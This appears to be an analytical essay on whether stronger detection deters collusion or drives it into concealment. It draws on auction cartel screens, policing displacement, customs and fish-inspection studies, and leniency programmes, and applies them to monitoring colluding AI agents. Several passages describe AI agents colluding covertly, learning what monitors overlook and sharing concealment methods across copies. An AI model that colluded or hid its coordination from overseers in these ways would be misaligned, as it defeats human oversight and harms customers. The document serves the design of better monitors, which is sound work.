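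Philosophers disagree about why a listener can understand what a speaker meant without being able to prove it. *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability* (Peet, 2024) compares communication to a lottery. A ticket holder can be almost certain that the ticket will lose without knowing that it will, and a listener can be similarly confident of what a speaker meant without knowing it. Sam Berstler, whose work MIT News described in April 2026, puts more weight on social norms that lead people to keep quiet about things they all know. If Berstler is right, an operator might be able to build a monitor that ignores those norms and acts on hints. The monitor would still have to avoid punishing innocent agents that happen to write something similar.

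In American antitrust law, according to *Proof of the Existence of a Conspiracy*, ambiguous statements are circumstantial evidence that can help prove an agreement when combined with other evidence. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official in charge of criminal antitrust enforcement, argued in a 2026 speech reported by Mondaq that the authorities' ability to detect collusion "grows" as companies use more software. Prosecutors still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the competitors agreed.

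Even a complete record of a conversation may not show whether the participants colluded. Antic, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2025) model two players who share an interest and know that an outsider will read everything they write. By talking back and forth, they can learn enough to make the decision they prefer without the outsider being able to tell whether it went against his interests. But deniability can limit what partners tell each other. Cheng, Kim and Tam (2026), in *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability*, study a receiver that must be able to justify its conduct using information it already had. Under some conditions, a secret message can then reveal only whether a quantity, such as demand, is above or below a cutoff. That might be enough to time a price rise, but not to agree on an exact price.

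### Whether more hiding means more harm

Harm can fall sharply even as the hidden share of collusion rises. In the selection example, the first round of detection cut colluding groups from 100 to 27. If hidden groups do as much damage as overt ones, harm was 73 percent lower until operators began copying the survivors.

People who worry about concealment reply that hidden collusion lasts longer. If the detector in that example runs once a month, a hidden group lasts ten months on average. An overt group would have lasted five months under an earlier, weaker detector that caught 20 percent of overt groups a month. If hidden and overt groups do the same damage per month, total harm would rise if more than half of the overt groups responded to the tougher detector by hiding, even if all the others stopped colluding.

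Hidden collusion can also leave overseers wrongly confident. When operators keep copying survivors in the selection example, 100 groups are colluding at the start of every round, but the detector flags 73 in the first round, 57 in the second and 32 in the third. An operator who measured progress by flags would think collusion had fallen by more than half, and might relax other safeguards or give the agents more freedom. The operator cannot tell from the count alone whether colluders are giving up or becoming harder to detect, because flags would decline in either case.

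## The case that the result depends on how the test is built

The deterrence and concealment views both treat a detector as an outside risk to colluders. But a detector can also change what colluders can do to each other. If cheating on a cartel leads to an investigation of every member, fear of that investigation may keep members loyal and so strengthen the collusion the test was meant to expose.

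*Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) models cartels that know which test they face and adapt to it. A buyer holds a long series of procurement auctions. In each one, firms submit sealed bids, and the lowest bidder wins the contract at the price it bid. No bid may exceed a ceiling called the reserve price, and everyone sees all the bids afterwards. On a date the firms know in advance, an antitrust authority applies a statistical test to the recent bids. A firm that fails faces an investigation and an expected penalty.

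Whether firms can collude depends on how much they care about the future, which the discount factor measures. At a discount factor of 0.4, a firm values earning 1 in the next auction as much as earning 0.4 today.

### A test that helps the cartel

One common screen looks for a sudden change in the winning bid, because prices often shift sharply when a cartel forms or collapses. *Cartel screening is for companies, law firms, and economic consultancies* (Harrington, 2021) gives the example of auctions in which Mexico's largest public health provider bought generic drugs. Prices were high and stable while the suppliers colluded, then much lower and more variable after the cartel collapsed. The change was visible in a simple plot of the data.

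Yet the same kind of screen can make collusion possible where it was impossible before. Suppose two firms have no costs, a reserve price of 1 and a discount factor of 0.4. If both always bid 1, each wins half the contracts and earns an average of 0.5 per auction, which has a present value of 0.5/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.83. A firm that bids just below 1 wins the current contract and earns almost 1, but its rival then retaliates and future profits fall to zero. Since 1 is more than 0.83, each firm would cheat. Agreeing on a lower price doesn't help, because it reduces both figures in the same proportion. Without a screen, two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to collude.

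Now suppose the authority announces that it will investigate both firms if the winning bid shifts by more than 0.3. The firms agree to bid 1, and to bid 0 forever if anyone cheats. A firm that cheats still earns almost 1 in the current auction, but its rival then retaliates, the winning bid falls from about 1 to 0, and both firms fail the test. The cheating firm cannot prevent this, because no firm can raise the lowest bid on its own. It would have earned 0.5 in the current auction by colluding, so it gains at most 0.5 by cheating. If the present value of the penalty exceeds 0.5, both firms keep colluding, and the buyer pays 1 for contracts that would otherwise have cost nothing.

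In the last auction before the test, retaliation would come too late to affect the result. The firms therefore bid 0.7, which is as far as the winning bid can move without failing the test. A firm that undercuts 0.7 pushes the winning bid past the limit and directly triggers the investigation.

Economists had warned of this danger before. Cyrenne (1999), in *On antitrust enforcement and the deterrence of collusive behaviour*, modelled a cartel that is certain to be detected and fined a fixed amount if it raises prices again after a price war. The threat of the fine can discipline members and let the cartel earn more.

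Harrington (2004), in *Cartel pricing dynamics in the presence of an antitrust authority*, found Cyrenne's model "less than compelling" but reached a similar conclusion with a different one. In his model, large price movements make buyers suspicious, so a new cartel raises its price gradually. A member that cheats would start a price war, which might expose everyone. The damages they would owe grow as the cartel continues, giving members increasing reason to avoid a price war. If steady prices never arouse suspicion, and only the fear of cheating had kept the cartel below the monopoly price, antitrust law may hold the price down at first, but the cartel eventually charges more than it would have without the law.

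This perverse effect depends on what triggers detection. In Harrington's model, antitrust law lowers the cartel's price in every period if the chance of detection doesn't depend on prices.

An intervention that limits how severely cartel members can punish each other should weaken the cartel. *Collusion in Auctions with Constrained Bids* (Chassang and Ortner, 2019) studies minimum prices, which stop members from punishing a cheat with very low bids. Its theory predicts that introducing a minimum price can lower winning bids, because collusion becomes harder to enforce. The paper finds evidence of this effect in Japanese public procurement.

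### Tests that a competing firm can pass

Ortner and colleagues' solution is to use only tests that a firm can pass by competing. They call a firm competitive if each of its bids gives it the best expected profit from the current auction, given how the other firms are bidding. A test is asymptotically safe if every such firm passes with a probability of at least

1 − G(M)

where M is the number of auctions the authority monitors and G(M) shrinks towards zero as M grows. This must hold in every market that the authority considers possible, and however the firm's rivals behave. G(M) is therefore an upper limit on the test's false-positive rate. In related work, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2023) use a stricter definition, under which competitive bidders pass with certainty.

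The screen for sudden jumps isn't safe, because an honest firm fails it when its rivals start a price war. A cartel can use the screen as a threat for the same reason. With a safe test, a member that leaves the cartel can pass by bidding competitively, whatever its former partners do. Competing never earns it less than zero on average, so the worst threat the cartel can make is a return to competition, which it could have made without any test.

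The argument requires the false-positive rate to be small relative to the penalty. If 1 percent of competitive firms fail the test and the penalty is worth 100 contracts, a competitive firm expects to lose the value of one contract. The guarantee also covers only firms that start competing before the monitored auctions begin. A firm that leaves the cartel halfway through may fail because of its earlier collusive bids.

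With enough data, safe tests create no new collusive equilibria (in an equilibrium, no firm can gain by changing its strategy alone). Any scheme a cartel can sustain under a safe test is therefore close to one it could have sustained without the test. Competitive firms' profits also hardly change. The test may still push a cartel into a less visible scheme, but if the cartel was already using its most profitable scheme, the new one cannot earn it more. This partly answers the worry about concealment, although the buyer doesn't always pay less when colluders earn less.

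Authorities can also combine tests. If they flag a firm for failing either of two safe tests, the combined false-positive rate is at most the sum of the two tests' rates, so the combination is still safe. If they flag only firms that fail both a safe and an unsafe test, the combination is also safe, because it never flags a firm that passed the safe test. An authority could therefore first look for a crude sign, such as unexpectedly high prices, and run a more complex safe test only where that sign appears.

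Some familiar screens need changes to become safe. Cartel members often take turns winning, so authorities look for firms that tend to lose when they have recently won a lot of work. An honest firm may show the same pattern because it is busy and its costs have risen, or because it is responding to a cartel whose members take turns.

Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*, solve this problem by looking only at auctions where the two lowest bids were almost equal. When firms compete, the winner of such an auction is effectively random, so narrow winners and narrow losers should have the same amount of recent work on average and be equally likely to have held the previous contract.

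They tried the second comparison on school milk auctions in Ohio, where dairies around Cincinnati had agreed not to undercut whichever firm had supplied a school district the year before. Narrow winners were significantly more likely than narrow losers to be the previous supplier in auctions where every bidder was implicated. The difference was not significant in auctions where no bidder was implicated, even though that sample was more than ten times as large.

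All these tests need a standard of innocent conduct. In an auction, profit maximisation provides one, but designers of an equivalent test for AI agents would often have to find another.

### Bids that are too close

Ortner and colleagues show that a safe test can make collusion collapse. Their test is similar to the variance screens that authorities already use to flag auctions with unusually similar bids. In their example, two colluding firms with equal costs do best if both bid the reserve price, so their bids tie in every auction.

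Competing firms should rarely come so close if preparing a bid costs money. Suppose it costs 0.1 and the reserve price is 1. A competitive firm bids only if it expects to recover this cost, so it must earn a margin of at least 0.1 on any contract it wins. Cutting its bid by 0.02 would give up at most a fifth of that margin. If the firm kept losing by less than 0.02, the cut would win enough extra contracts to pay for itself.

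In general, a competitive firm expects to tie or lose by less than Δ in at most a fraction Δ/κ of auctions, where κ is the cost of preparing a bid. With these numbers, the limit is 20 percent. The authority sets its threshold higher, say at 25 percent, and flags firms that exceed it.

This can end collusion. Suppose the discount factor is 5/9, the lowest at which the two firms can collude without a test. Either firm could take the whole contract by undercutting, so collusion lasts only if their joint future profits are worth at least as much as the current winning bid. When both bid 1, they jointly earn 0.8 per auction after paying for two bids. A discount factor of 5/9 makes those future profits worth 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, which equals the winning bid and is just enough to sustain collusion.

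To pass the test, the firms must keep their bids apart in many auctions. The loser cannot bid above the reserve price, so the winner has to bid less. If average joint profit falls to 0.79, future profits are worth only 0.9875, and the firms cannot sustain a winning bid above that. But a winning bid of 0.9875 gives them a joint profit of only 0.7875, so the auction before it can support only an even lower one. The highest sustainable bid keeps falling with each step back from the monitored period, and about 40 auctions back it no longer covers the cost of preparing two bids. Firms that foresee this have no reason to start colluding.

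This collapse occurs only when the discount factor is at or slightly above the minimum for collusion. More patient firms have profits to spare, so they can accept a slightly lower price and keep colluding. The example also assumes that the buyer cancels an auction with only one bidder. Otherwise, the firms could take turns bidding alone. Many public buyers require several bids. North Carolina, for example, requires at least three for construction and repair contracts.

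The test may also need a lot of data. Ortner and colleagues prove that its false-positive rate is at most e^(−α²M/2), where M is the number of auctions and α is the gap between the threshold and the limit for competitive firms. With a threshold of 25 percent and a limit of 20 percent, the authority needs almost 3,700 auctions to guarantee a false-positive rate below 1 percent. A threshold of 40 percent reduces this to about 230 auctions, but the cartel then has to lower its average winning bid by only 0.004 instead of 0.01. The actual false-positive rate may be well below the bound, so an authority might need less data.

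Real bidding costs also tend to be smaller than in this example. Ortner and colleagues cite an estimate that bidding on California highway contracts costs 2.2 to 3.9 percent of the expected project cost. The lower the bidding cost, the closer two bids must be to count as suspicious.

### Bids that are missing

A cartel that expects the authority to look for close bids can avoid them. Ortner and colleagues looked for signs of this in about 400 auctions held by the Japanese city of Tsuchiura between May 2007 and October 2009. The typical auction had five bidders and a winning bid of about $98,000. Chassang and Ortner had already found evidence of collusion there.

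The researchers calculated the gap between each bid and the lowest rival bid, as a share of the reserve price. In a large set of auctions, some of these gaps should be tiny by chance, but in Tsuchiura hardly any were. Winning bids very close to the reserve price were also rare. A cartel trying to pass the close-bids test would produce both patterns.

The gap is evidence against competition. A firm that wins with bids of 95 while the next lowest bid is almost always 97 or more could raise its bids by 1 percent and lose hardly any contracts. A firm trying to maximise its profit from each auction would do so. The missing-bids test flags a firm if it could have raised all its bids by a small percentage and lost a smaller percentage of its contracts. This test is safe whatever the authority believes about the market.

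A cartel that spreads out its bids to pass the close-bids test can therefore fail the missing-bids test. To pass both, it has to avoid frequent near-ties but still place losing bids close enough that the winner couldn't profit by bidding more. This limits how the cartel can arrange its bids.

Other data support the link between missing bids and collusion. Ortner and colleagues report that missing bids are more common in auctions with high winning bids. In industries investigated for bid-rigging, missing bids were also more common before the investigation than after it.

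Evidence like this could help when collusion is visible but hard to prove. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that conduct merely consistent with collusion, such as simultaneous price increases, is not enough for a lawsuit to proceed. Ortner and colleagues argue that failing a safe test is stronger evidence, since competition cannot easily explain it. A court might still question whether the firms were maximising profit in each auction, which the definition of competition assumes.

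It is less clear that the Tsuchiura firms left the gap to avoid detection. Ortner and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive", and they do not show that the firms knew of any screen for close bids. But they note that companies adapt to other rules, for example by keeping mergers just below the size that triggers a review.

They also acknowledge a rival explanation, in which a mediator coordinated the bids. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, studied a bidding ring that kept the winning bid secret from the designated losers when it feared they might cheat. A loser that doesn't know the winning bid cannot undercut it precisely, so it may cheat and still lose the auction. The researchers fitted a model to the ring's bids and estimated that choosing the winning bid partly at random and keeping it secret could raise profits by about 56 percent.

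If this explains the gap in Tsuchiura, the firms were protecting themselves from one another rather than from the authorities. Missing bids would still be a sign of collusion, but they would not show that a detector had changed anyone's behaviour.

### When firms learn how a screen works

A field experiment offers better evidence of adaptation. *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance* (Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2024) studied construction auctions run by Japan's infrastructure ministry, which scores each bid by dividing its quality by its price. Like the Ohio study, it compared bidders who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. If firms are competing, the two groups should bid the same price on average.

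They tested more than 4,000 firms, inspected the data for those that failed, and selected 240 whose bidding seemed inconsistent with competition. In February 2019, they sent letters to 107 of these firms, chosen by randomising groups of firms that often bid together. Each letter explained the test and compared the firm's bids with those of a company from a known bid-rigging scheme.

Before the letters, narrow losers in the treated group charged about 2 percent more than the winner. Afterwards, the gap was 0.3 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. In the group that got no letter, the gap fell only from 1.9 to 1.4 percent. If the letters had no effect, random assignment would produce a fall this large, relative to the group that got no letter, about 5 percent of the time. The result of a second test, which compared the scores of firms with similar prices, moved in the same direction,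 but that change could easily have been chance.

The firms do not seem to have stopped colluding. Winning bids stayed at about 95 percent of the reserve price, though they usually fall sharply when a cartel collapses. Losing firms also submitted more bids above the reserve price, which had no chance of winning. Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that the cartels were hiding the evidence.

This result fits the concealment view, but the letters only told firms how a test worked. They came from researchers, not an authority, and no publicity or official action followed. Kawai and Nakabayashi contrast their result with two cases where newspapers had reported the suspicions. Dealers on the Nasdaq stock exchange changed their pricing soon after such reports, and banks stopped understating the interest rates they submitted for LIBOR, a benchmark for loans. Firms may therefore hide collusion when they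 learn about a screen but face no credible threat, and be deterred from colluding when exposure seems likely.

The experiment also shows why one screen may not be enough. Harrington (2021) argues that cartels can generally avoid detection only by giving up some profit. The Japanese firms appear to have avoided this loss, since their winning bids did not fall. But submitting a bid that cannot win is much like staying out of an auction, which authorities already treat as a warning sign. According to Kawai and Nakabayashi, the cartels could adapt to the original test only by making such bids or by lowering the winning price. If the authority also watched for such bids, lowering the price might be the only option left.

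### Unsafe tests and silent tests

A test can avoid helping cartels without being safe. Some screens look for losing bids that don't reflect a firm's costs, such as its distance from the building site. An honest firm could fail such a screen when bidding against a cartel, because its best bid then depends on what the cartel does as well as on its own costs. But it could always pass by making its bids follow its costs, even if this earned it a little less, so the cartel cannot force it to fail or use the test as a threat. Such a test may still wrongly flag honest firms, and an authority has to weigh that harm against the extra collusion the test catches.

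Safe tests have a different drawback, which is that they may stop flagging collusion. In the model, cartels that survive a safe test adapt until they are very likely to pass it. If the penalty, valued at the start of monitoring, is 50 times the most a firm could earn from all later auctions, the firm's chance of failing is at most 2 percent plus the false-positive rate. At any higher risk, the firm would stop colluding.

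A test that flags nobody may still be working. Harrington (2003), in *Some implications of antitrust laws for cartel pricing*, describes a cartel that charges less because of antitrust law, even though its chance of detection is zero. Similarly, the close-bids test can prevent a cartel from forming without flagging any firms. But an absence of flags, like a fall in their number, can also mean that colluders have adapted.

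To tell these cases apart, the authority needs evidence beyond the test result. It could introduce the test in some markets and not in others, then compare what buyers pay. If Kawai and Nakabayashi had used only the first test, their letters would have seemed to work. They could distinguish concealment from competition because they also had winning bids for both groups of firms.

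## Evidence from policing and inspections on whether offenders stop or move

The Japanese bidders who learned how a screen worked kept their prices and changed their losing bids. Criminologists call this kind of shift displacement, and they have spent decades measuring how often it follows a police crackdown. After a crackdown on street robbery, for example, offenders might move to another street, wait until the officers leave, pick different victims, change how they rob people, or switch to another offence such as burglary.

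Colluding agents could respond to a tougher detector by moving to another marketplace, for instance, or by colluding at hours when nobody reviews their messages. Switching from overt to hidden collusion is a change of method, because the agents keep the same partners, victims and aims. Most of the evidence from policing concerns changes of place, so it applies to hidden collusion only indirectly. A few studies of inspections are more directly relevant, because the researchers could see offenders change their methods.

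### Crime near a police crackdown

Hot-spots policing concentrates officers on the few corners, blocks or addresses with the most crime. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests of this approach. Each test compared places that got extra police attention with places that got the usual amount, and 62 of the 78 reported noteworthy reductions in crime.

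The average effect was 0.132 standard deviations. Under the review's formula for converting crime counts, that is roughly 21 percent less crime than the trend in the comparison places would predict. Effects ranged from 0.102 for violent crime to 0.244 for drug offences. In the 27 studies that chose the treated places at random, the average effect was smaller but still statistically significant.

To look for displacement, researchers usually draw a catchment area around each targeted place, often one or two blocks wide, and count the crimes recorded there before and after. One summary of the result is the weighted displacement quotient. Write T, N and C for the number of crimes in the targeted, nearby and control areas. The quotient is:

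(change in N/C) ÷ (change in T/C)

Suppose crime falls from 100 to 70 in the targeted area, rises from 200 to 206 nearby, and stays at 1,000 in the control area. The quotient is 0.006 ÷ −0.03, or −0.2, so a fifth of the prevented crimes reappeared nearby. A quotient below −1 would mean that more crimes moved nearby than were prevented in the targeted area, and a positive one would mean that crime fell nearby too.

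Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, found 44 eligible studies, 16 of which had enough data for a meta-analysis. Crime fell significantly in the targeted areas. It did not change significantly in the surrounding catchment areas, though the trend was towards less crime. Telep, Weisburd and colleagues (2014), in *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, looked at areas larger than hot spots. They found 43 studies and combined the results of 20. Crime again fell significantly, with no significant displacement or diffusion of benefits. Braga and colleagues, who had more studies, concluded that benefits were more likely than crime to spread to the surrounding streets.

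These reviews are good evidence against the idea that blocked offenders always move. They are weaker evidence that offenders rarely move, because normal variation in crime can hide displacement, as Pease warned. In the example above, chance alone would typically change the nearby count by about 20 crimes from one period to the next, so a researcher could not detect the six that moved and might not have noticed even if all 30 prevented crimes had moved.

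### The Bogotá experiment

*Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) criticizes earlier hot-spots research because the typical study had fewer than 30 targeted places in each group, and because some researchers looked for displacement only within a block or two, or only after the extra policing had ended.

Their own experiment was much larger. In 2016, they worked with the city of Bogotá to select 1,919 street segments (stretches between two intersections) with moderate to high crime. For eight months, police increased patrols from about 92 to 169 minutes a day on 756 randomly chosen segments. The city also assigned 201 segments to receive better lighting and clean-up, including 75 that got extra patrols. The researchers then counted reported crimes on these streets and on tens of thousands of others within 250 metres.

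The two programmes together prevented about 100 crimes on the treated streets. Patrols seemed to raise crime on nearby streets by 0.017 crimes per street over eight months, or one extra crime for every 59 streets. Across about 52,000 such streets, that adds up to roughly 870 crimes. No study of 30 hot spots could have detected such a small increase per street.

The best estimate is that the total number of reported crimes rose by 813, or 2 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 914 fewer crimes to 1,926 more, so the experiment makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't show that the programme backfired. In the version published in 2021, Blattman and colleagues rule out a fall in total crime of more than 2 percent.

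Property crime and violent crime seemed to respond differently. The estimates show 990 more property crimes across the city and 177 fewer violent ones, including 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults. Neither change is statistically significant, and a difference this large between them would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. Blattman and colleagues suggest that many violent crimes come from a passing impulse, so a patrol that prevents a fight may prevent it for good. A thief who needs money still needs it after the patrol has passed, and may steal elsewhere.

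A smaller study in Newark, which Braga and colleagues include, found a similar split. Overall violence fell in the surrounding blocks and during the hours when the operation was inactive, but there were signs that robbery moved to those blocks and hours. Collusion for profit has more in common with robbery than with a drunken fight, because the motive lasts as long as collusion is profitable.

However, a lasting motive doesn't guarantee that offenders will move. Car theft is usually planned and done for money, but a policing experiment in Medellín found no displacement. Collazos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Hot spots policing in a high-crime environment*, identified 967 hot spots and randomly assigned 384 to six months of extra patrols. They estimate that car thefts fell by about 11 percent across the city, and thefts also fell in nearby hot spots.

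The Bogotá estimates also depend on assumptions about how far crime travels. When the researchers counted the treated streets nearby, instead of only checking whether there was one, the apparent increase in crime disappeared. Braga and colleagues, responding to an earlier version of the study, also objected that some treated and untreated streets were next to each other, so the patrols probably affected both, and that the measure of property crime included robberies but left out burglaries.

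Crime fell most on the 75 streets that got both patrols and city services. The 2019 estimate is a fall of 57 percent, and the published one is 45.6 percent, according to CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a summary of policing research. By chance, these streets had more crime to begin with, which makes the estimate less reliable. The researchers also roughly estimated the effect of giving every treated street both programmes. Those streets would have had 373 fewer crimes, but the city as a whole would have had 664 more because of displacement.

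### Customs inspections that moved smuggling

A police officer on a corner makes almost every kind of street crime there riskier, so offenders who want to continue have to go elsewhere. An inspector who checks for only one kind of fraud doesn't make the other kinds riskier, so offenders can stay where they are and change their method, as importers did in the Philippines.

In *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, Yang (2008) studied a programme in which private firms inspected goods before they left for the Philippines, to stop importers from understating their value to reduce duty. In the period he studied, it covered goods from nine Asian countries and exempted shipments declared at less than $5,000. Importers exploited the exemption by splitting large shipments or declaring false values. In 1990, the government lowered the limit without warning, first to $2,500 and then to $500. Goods from all other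 countries needed no inspection, so Yang could use them as a comparison group.

The new limit reduced use of the trick it targeted. Shipments declared at between $500 and $5,000 fell by 1.7 percent of the value of imports from the inspected countries, relative to the comparison group. But shipments to export processing zones rose by 2.7 percent of imports. Factories in these zones could bring in materials without duty or inspection, and smugglers could divert the goods to the domestic market. Yang could not reject that total use of the methods he tracked was unchanged. He could see only methods that appear in customs records, so he probably missed some displacement.

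Yang explains the switch by the costs of the two methods. Splitting shipments is cheap to start but expensive to continue, since every small package needs its own freight and paperwork. Smuggling through a zone requires a licensed factory or a partner who has one, but each shipment after that costs little. If D is the duty an importer owes and r is the share of its goods that it smuggles, its gain is:

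rD − cr² − F

c reflects the running costs, which include the risk of punishment, and F is the cost of setting up the method. The importer does best by smuggling a share of D/2c. Suppose splitting shipments has no set-up cost, and the new limit raises its c from 10 to 20. The zone has a c of 8 and a set-up cost of 1. The table shows each importer's best result with each method.

| Importer | Splitting, old limit | Splitting, new limit | Export zone |
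|---|---|---|---|
| Large (D = 10) | Smuggles 50%, gains 2.5 | Smuggles 25%, gains 1.25 | Smuggles 62.5%, gains 2.1 |
| Small (D = 4) | Smuggles 20%, gains 0.4 | Smuggles 10%, gains 0.2 | Smuggles 25%, loses 0.5 |

Both importers start by splitting shipments. Under the new limit, the small importer keeps splitting and smuggles half as much. The large one pays to set up in the zone, which it would not have done without the tougher enforcement, and then smuggles more than before because its new method is cheaper to run.

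As the model predicts, more goods moved to the zones when tariffs were higher and import volumes were larger. For paper products, a tariff 10 percentage points higher would have moved an additional 1.6 percent of imports. The link with tariffs suggests that importers were avoiding duty, not just the inconvenience of an inspection.

Yang estimates that the lower limit cost the government $36.8 million over 15 months. Much of this went on fees for inspecting more shipments, but even without those fees, the government lost about $11 million more in duty than it gained. These figures depend on the estimated shift to the zones being accurate. Some of the lost duty may also reflect legal behaviour, since a manufacturer that really moved its factory to a zone no longer owed duty on its materials.

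### Fish sellers who learned what inspectors missed

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, mention a similar case in Ecuador. When the tax authority got better information about firms' revenues, the firms reported higher costs and kept their tax bills the same. The paper's own experiment, in Chile, tested whether the design of inspections affects how well offenders adapt.

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. In 2015, the national fisheries service sent inspectors to street markets, where a vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. Vendors travel between markets in fixed groups called circuits, and researchers randomly chose 83 of 106 circuits for inspection. They also sent mystery shoppers, trained to look like ordinary customers, who asked for hake even when none was on display. The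 shoppers' reports on individual stalls never reached the inspectors.

Inspections alone made vendors 17.8 percentage points less likely to sell fresh hake openly than vendors who got no intervention. About 43 percent of vendors in that comparison group had been selling hake before the inspections began. But when the researchers counted all hake sales, the fall was only 13 points and no longer statistically significant. Some vendors kept hake in a cooler behind the stall. Others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban, because inspectors were more lenient about frozen fish. Many of them admitted to the shoppers that it was fresh.

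By the end of the month, nearly 70 percent of stalls still selling hake in the inspected markets were hiding it or claiming it was frozen. Some vendors had clearly changed their behaviour, so the high share was not just a result of open sellers stopping. In markets more than 10 kilometres from any inspected market, the shoppers found no hidden or supposedly frozen hake after inspections began.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the change with a model in which vendors learn from each inspection that inspectors are likely to return, which discourages selling, and also learn what inspectors overlook, which makes hiding more effective. Suppose that selling hake earns 10, the fine is 40, and the chance of an inspection is 30 percent. Selling openly loses 2 on average. If hiding costs 1 and prevents a fine in only 10 percent of inspections, it loses 1.8, so the vendor stops selling. Once the vendor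 can escape a fine in 60 percent of inspections, hiding earns 4.2, even though inspectors come just as often.

The researchers had inspectors visit 39 circuits on a regular schedule, such as Monday and Wednesday at 9 a.m., and 44 circuits on unpredictable days. The estimates below cover every form of hake sale, including hidden and "frozen" fish.

| Type of inspection | Change in the chance that a stall sold hake |
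|---|---|
| Predictable | −6.0 points |
| Unpredictable | −19.2 points |
| Twice a week | −7.0 points |
| Once a week | −16.2 points |

Unpredictable inspections worked significantly better. Under a regular schedule, vendors could learn which market the inspectors visited and sell at the others, which is displacement in place and time. Records for individual vendors support this explanation. The same vendor was more likely to sell hake, and less likely to hide it, on days and in markets where inspectors had not appeared. But the fisheries service chose those markets for practical reasons, so this comparison was not randomized.

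The result for frequency is more surprising but less certain. Vendors who saw inspectors twice as often may have found the loopholes sooner, but a difference this large could easily be due to chance. In the researchers' simulations, frequent inspections do worse for a time but better in the long run. The ban lasted a month, too short to test that prediction.

A separate campaign of letters, flyers and posters asked consumers not to buy hake in September. It reduced open sales by 13.3 points and all sales by 13.1, and vendors exposed only to the campaign hid nothing. The campaign made hake less profitable to sell, and hiding the fish from inspectors could not restore demand. In the terms of the model at the start, it lowered the gain from the offence, whether overt or concealed.

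### How far the evidence carries over to AI agents

The policing reviews and the inspection studies reach different conclusions partly because their data can detect different things. Most hot-spots studies rely on official records, such as calls to the police and reported crimes. If a drug dealer leaves a corner and starts delivering to customers' homes, recorded crime falls at the corner and may not change on neighbouring streets, so a reviewer would count this as deterrence.

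Official records miss many crimes even when offenders don't change their methods. In the Bogotá survey, only about 27 percent of victims said they had reported the crime, and another 9 percent had tried to. Extra patrols did not seem to change people's willingness to report, so this underreporting need not distort comparisons between streets. But when offenders respond to enforcement by hiding their crimes better, the enforcement itself causes the records to miss more. Collusion is especially prone to this because customers who pay an inflated price often don't know there is anything to report. The reviews therefore give some reason to think that blocked colluders won't all move to an equally visible scheme elsewhere, but little reason to think they won't conceal their collusion better.

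Switching methods may also be easier for software than for people. Hake sellers who hid their fish gave up the display that attracts customers. When the United States tightened control of its border with Mexico, migrants moved to more remote crossing points. Gathmann (2008), in *Effects of enforcement on illegal markets*, estimates that this detour raised the cost of migrating by $140, more than twice the increase in what smugglers charged. Such burdens persuade some people to stop and make the offence less rewarding for those who continue.

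An AI agent's operator can copy whatever the agent has learned. In the customs example, a small importer would not pay 1 to set up in an export zone. But if 10 small importers could share one set-up, each would pay 0.1 and gain 0.4 from using the zone, which is more than the 0.2 they could gain by splitting shipments. Similarly, a method of concealment that takes too much effort for one agent to develop could be worthwhile for a thousand copies. Copying does not remove the difficulties of using the method, such as misunderstandings between partners.

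Agents may also learn faster than the fish sellers. After their fourth inspection, nearly all the sellers who still sold hake had turned to hiding or "freezing" it. An agent can learn from earlier checks in this way only if it keeps a record of them between tasks or its developer retrains it on the results.

Unpredictable checks would make it harder for such an agent to learn when it is safe to collude, but it could still learn what the checks overlook. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, vendors discover loopholes equally fast under predictable and unpredictable schedules if the total number of inspections is the same. If an operator reviewed agents' messages at random times but never looked at their prices or bids, the agents could still collude safely through those.

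## What cartels did after leniency programmes arrived

To uncover cartels that inspectors might miss, a leniency programme spares or reduces punishment for a member that confesses and gives evidence. The United States introduced the first effective programme in 1993, and the European Commission followed in 1996. By 2019, 53 jurisdictions had one, according to *25 Years of Leniency Programs* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2019).

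Leniency programmes made collusion riskier from known dates, so economists can compare what firms did before and after. Some firms seem to have stopped colluding. Others bought their former cartel partners, and some may have started using public statements to share information they could no longer safely share in private.

### Why a member would confess

Levenstein and Suslow (2015), in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, write down the choice facing a cartel member. It keeps colluding as long as:

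profit from colluding − θΩ > profit from cheating − L

Here θ is the chance that the authorities detect the cartel, Ω is the penalty for a member that hasn't confessed, and L is the penalty for one that cheats and then confesses. A leniency programme lowers L, which makes cheating more attractive. It also raises θ, because any member can now report the others.

A member also has to guess what its partners will do. Suppose two firms each expect to earn another 30 from their cartel if neither confesses. The fine is 100, and the authorities have a 10 percent chance of convicting both without a confession. Under a leniency programme, the first to confess pays nothing and the other pays the full 100. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first, so each pays 50 on average.

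A firm that trusts its partner completely will stay quiet, because an average fine of 10 is better than losing 30 in profit. But suppose it thinks the partner will confess with probability q. If the partner does confess, the cartel's profit is gone either way, so the firm compares these costs:

- staying quiet: 100q + 10(1 − q)
- confessing: 50q + 30(1 − q)

When the chance of conviction is 10 percent, a firm does better by confessing once q, the chance that its partner confesses, exceeds about 29 percent. If a better detector raises the chance of conviction to 25 percent, the firm confesses once q exceeds 9 percent. If the chance of conviction is above 30 percent, the firm confesses even when it is sure that its partner won't.

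In Harrington's 2013 model, from *Corporate Leniency Programs When Firms Have Private Information*, a cartel member fears both that it will be convicted even if no one confesses and that a partner will confess. A detector can increase both fears, so it may bring down a cartel that it would never have flagged.

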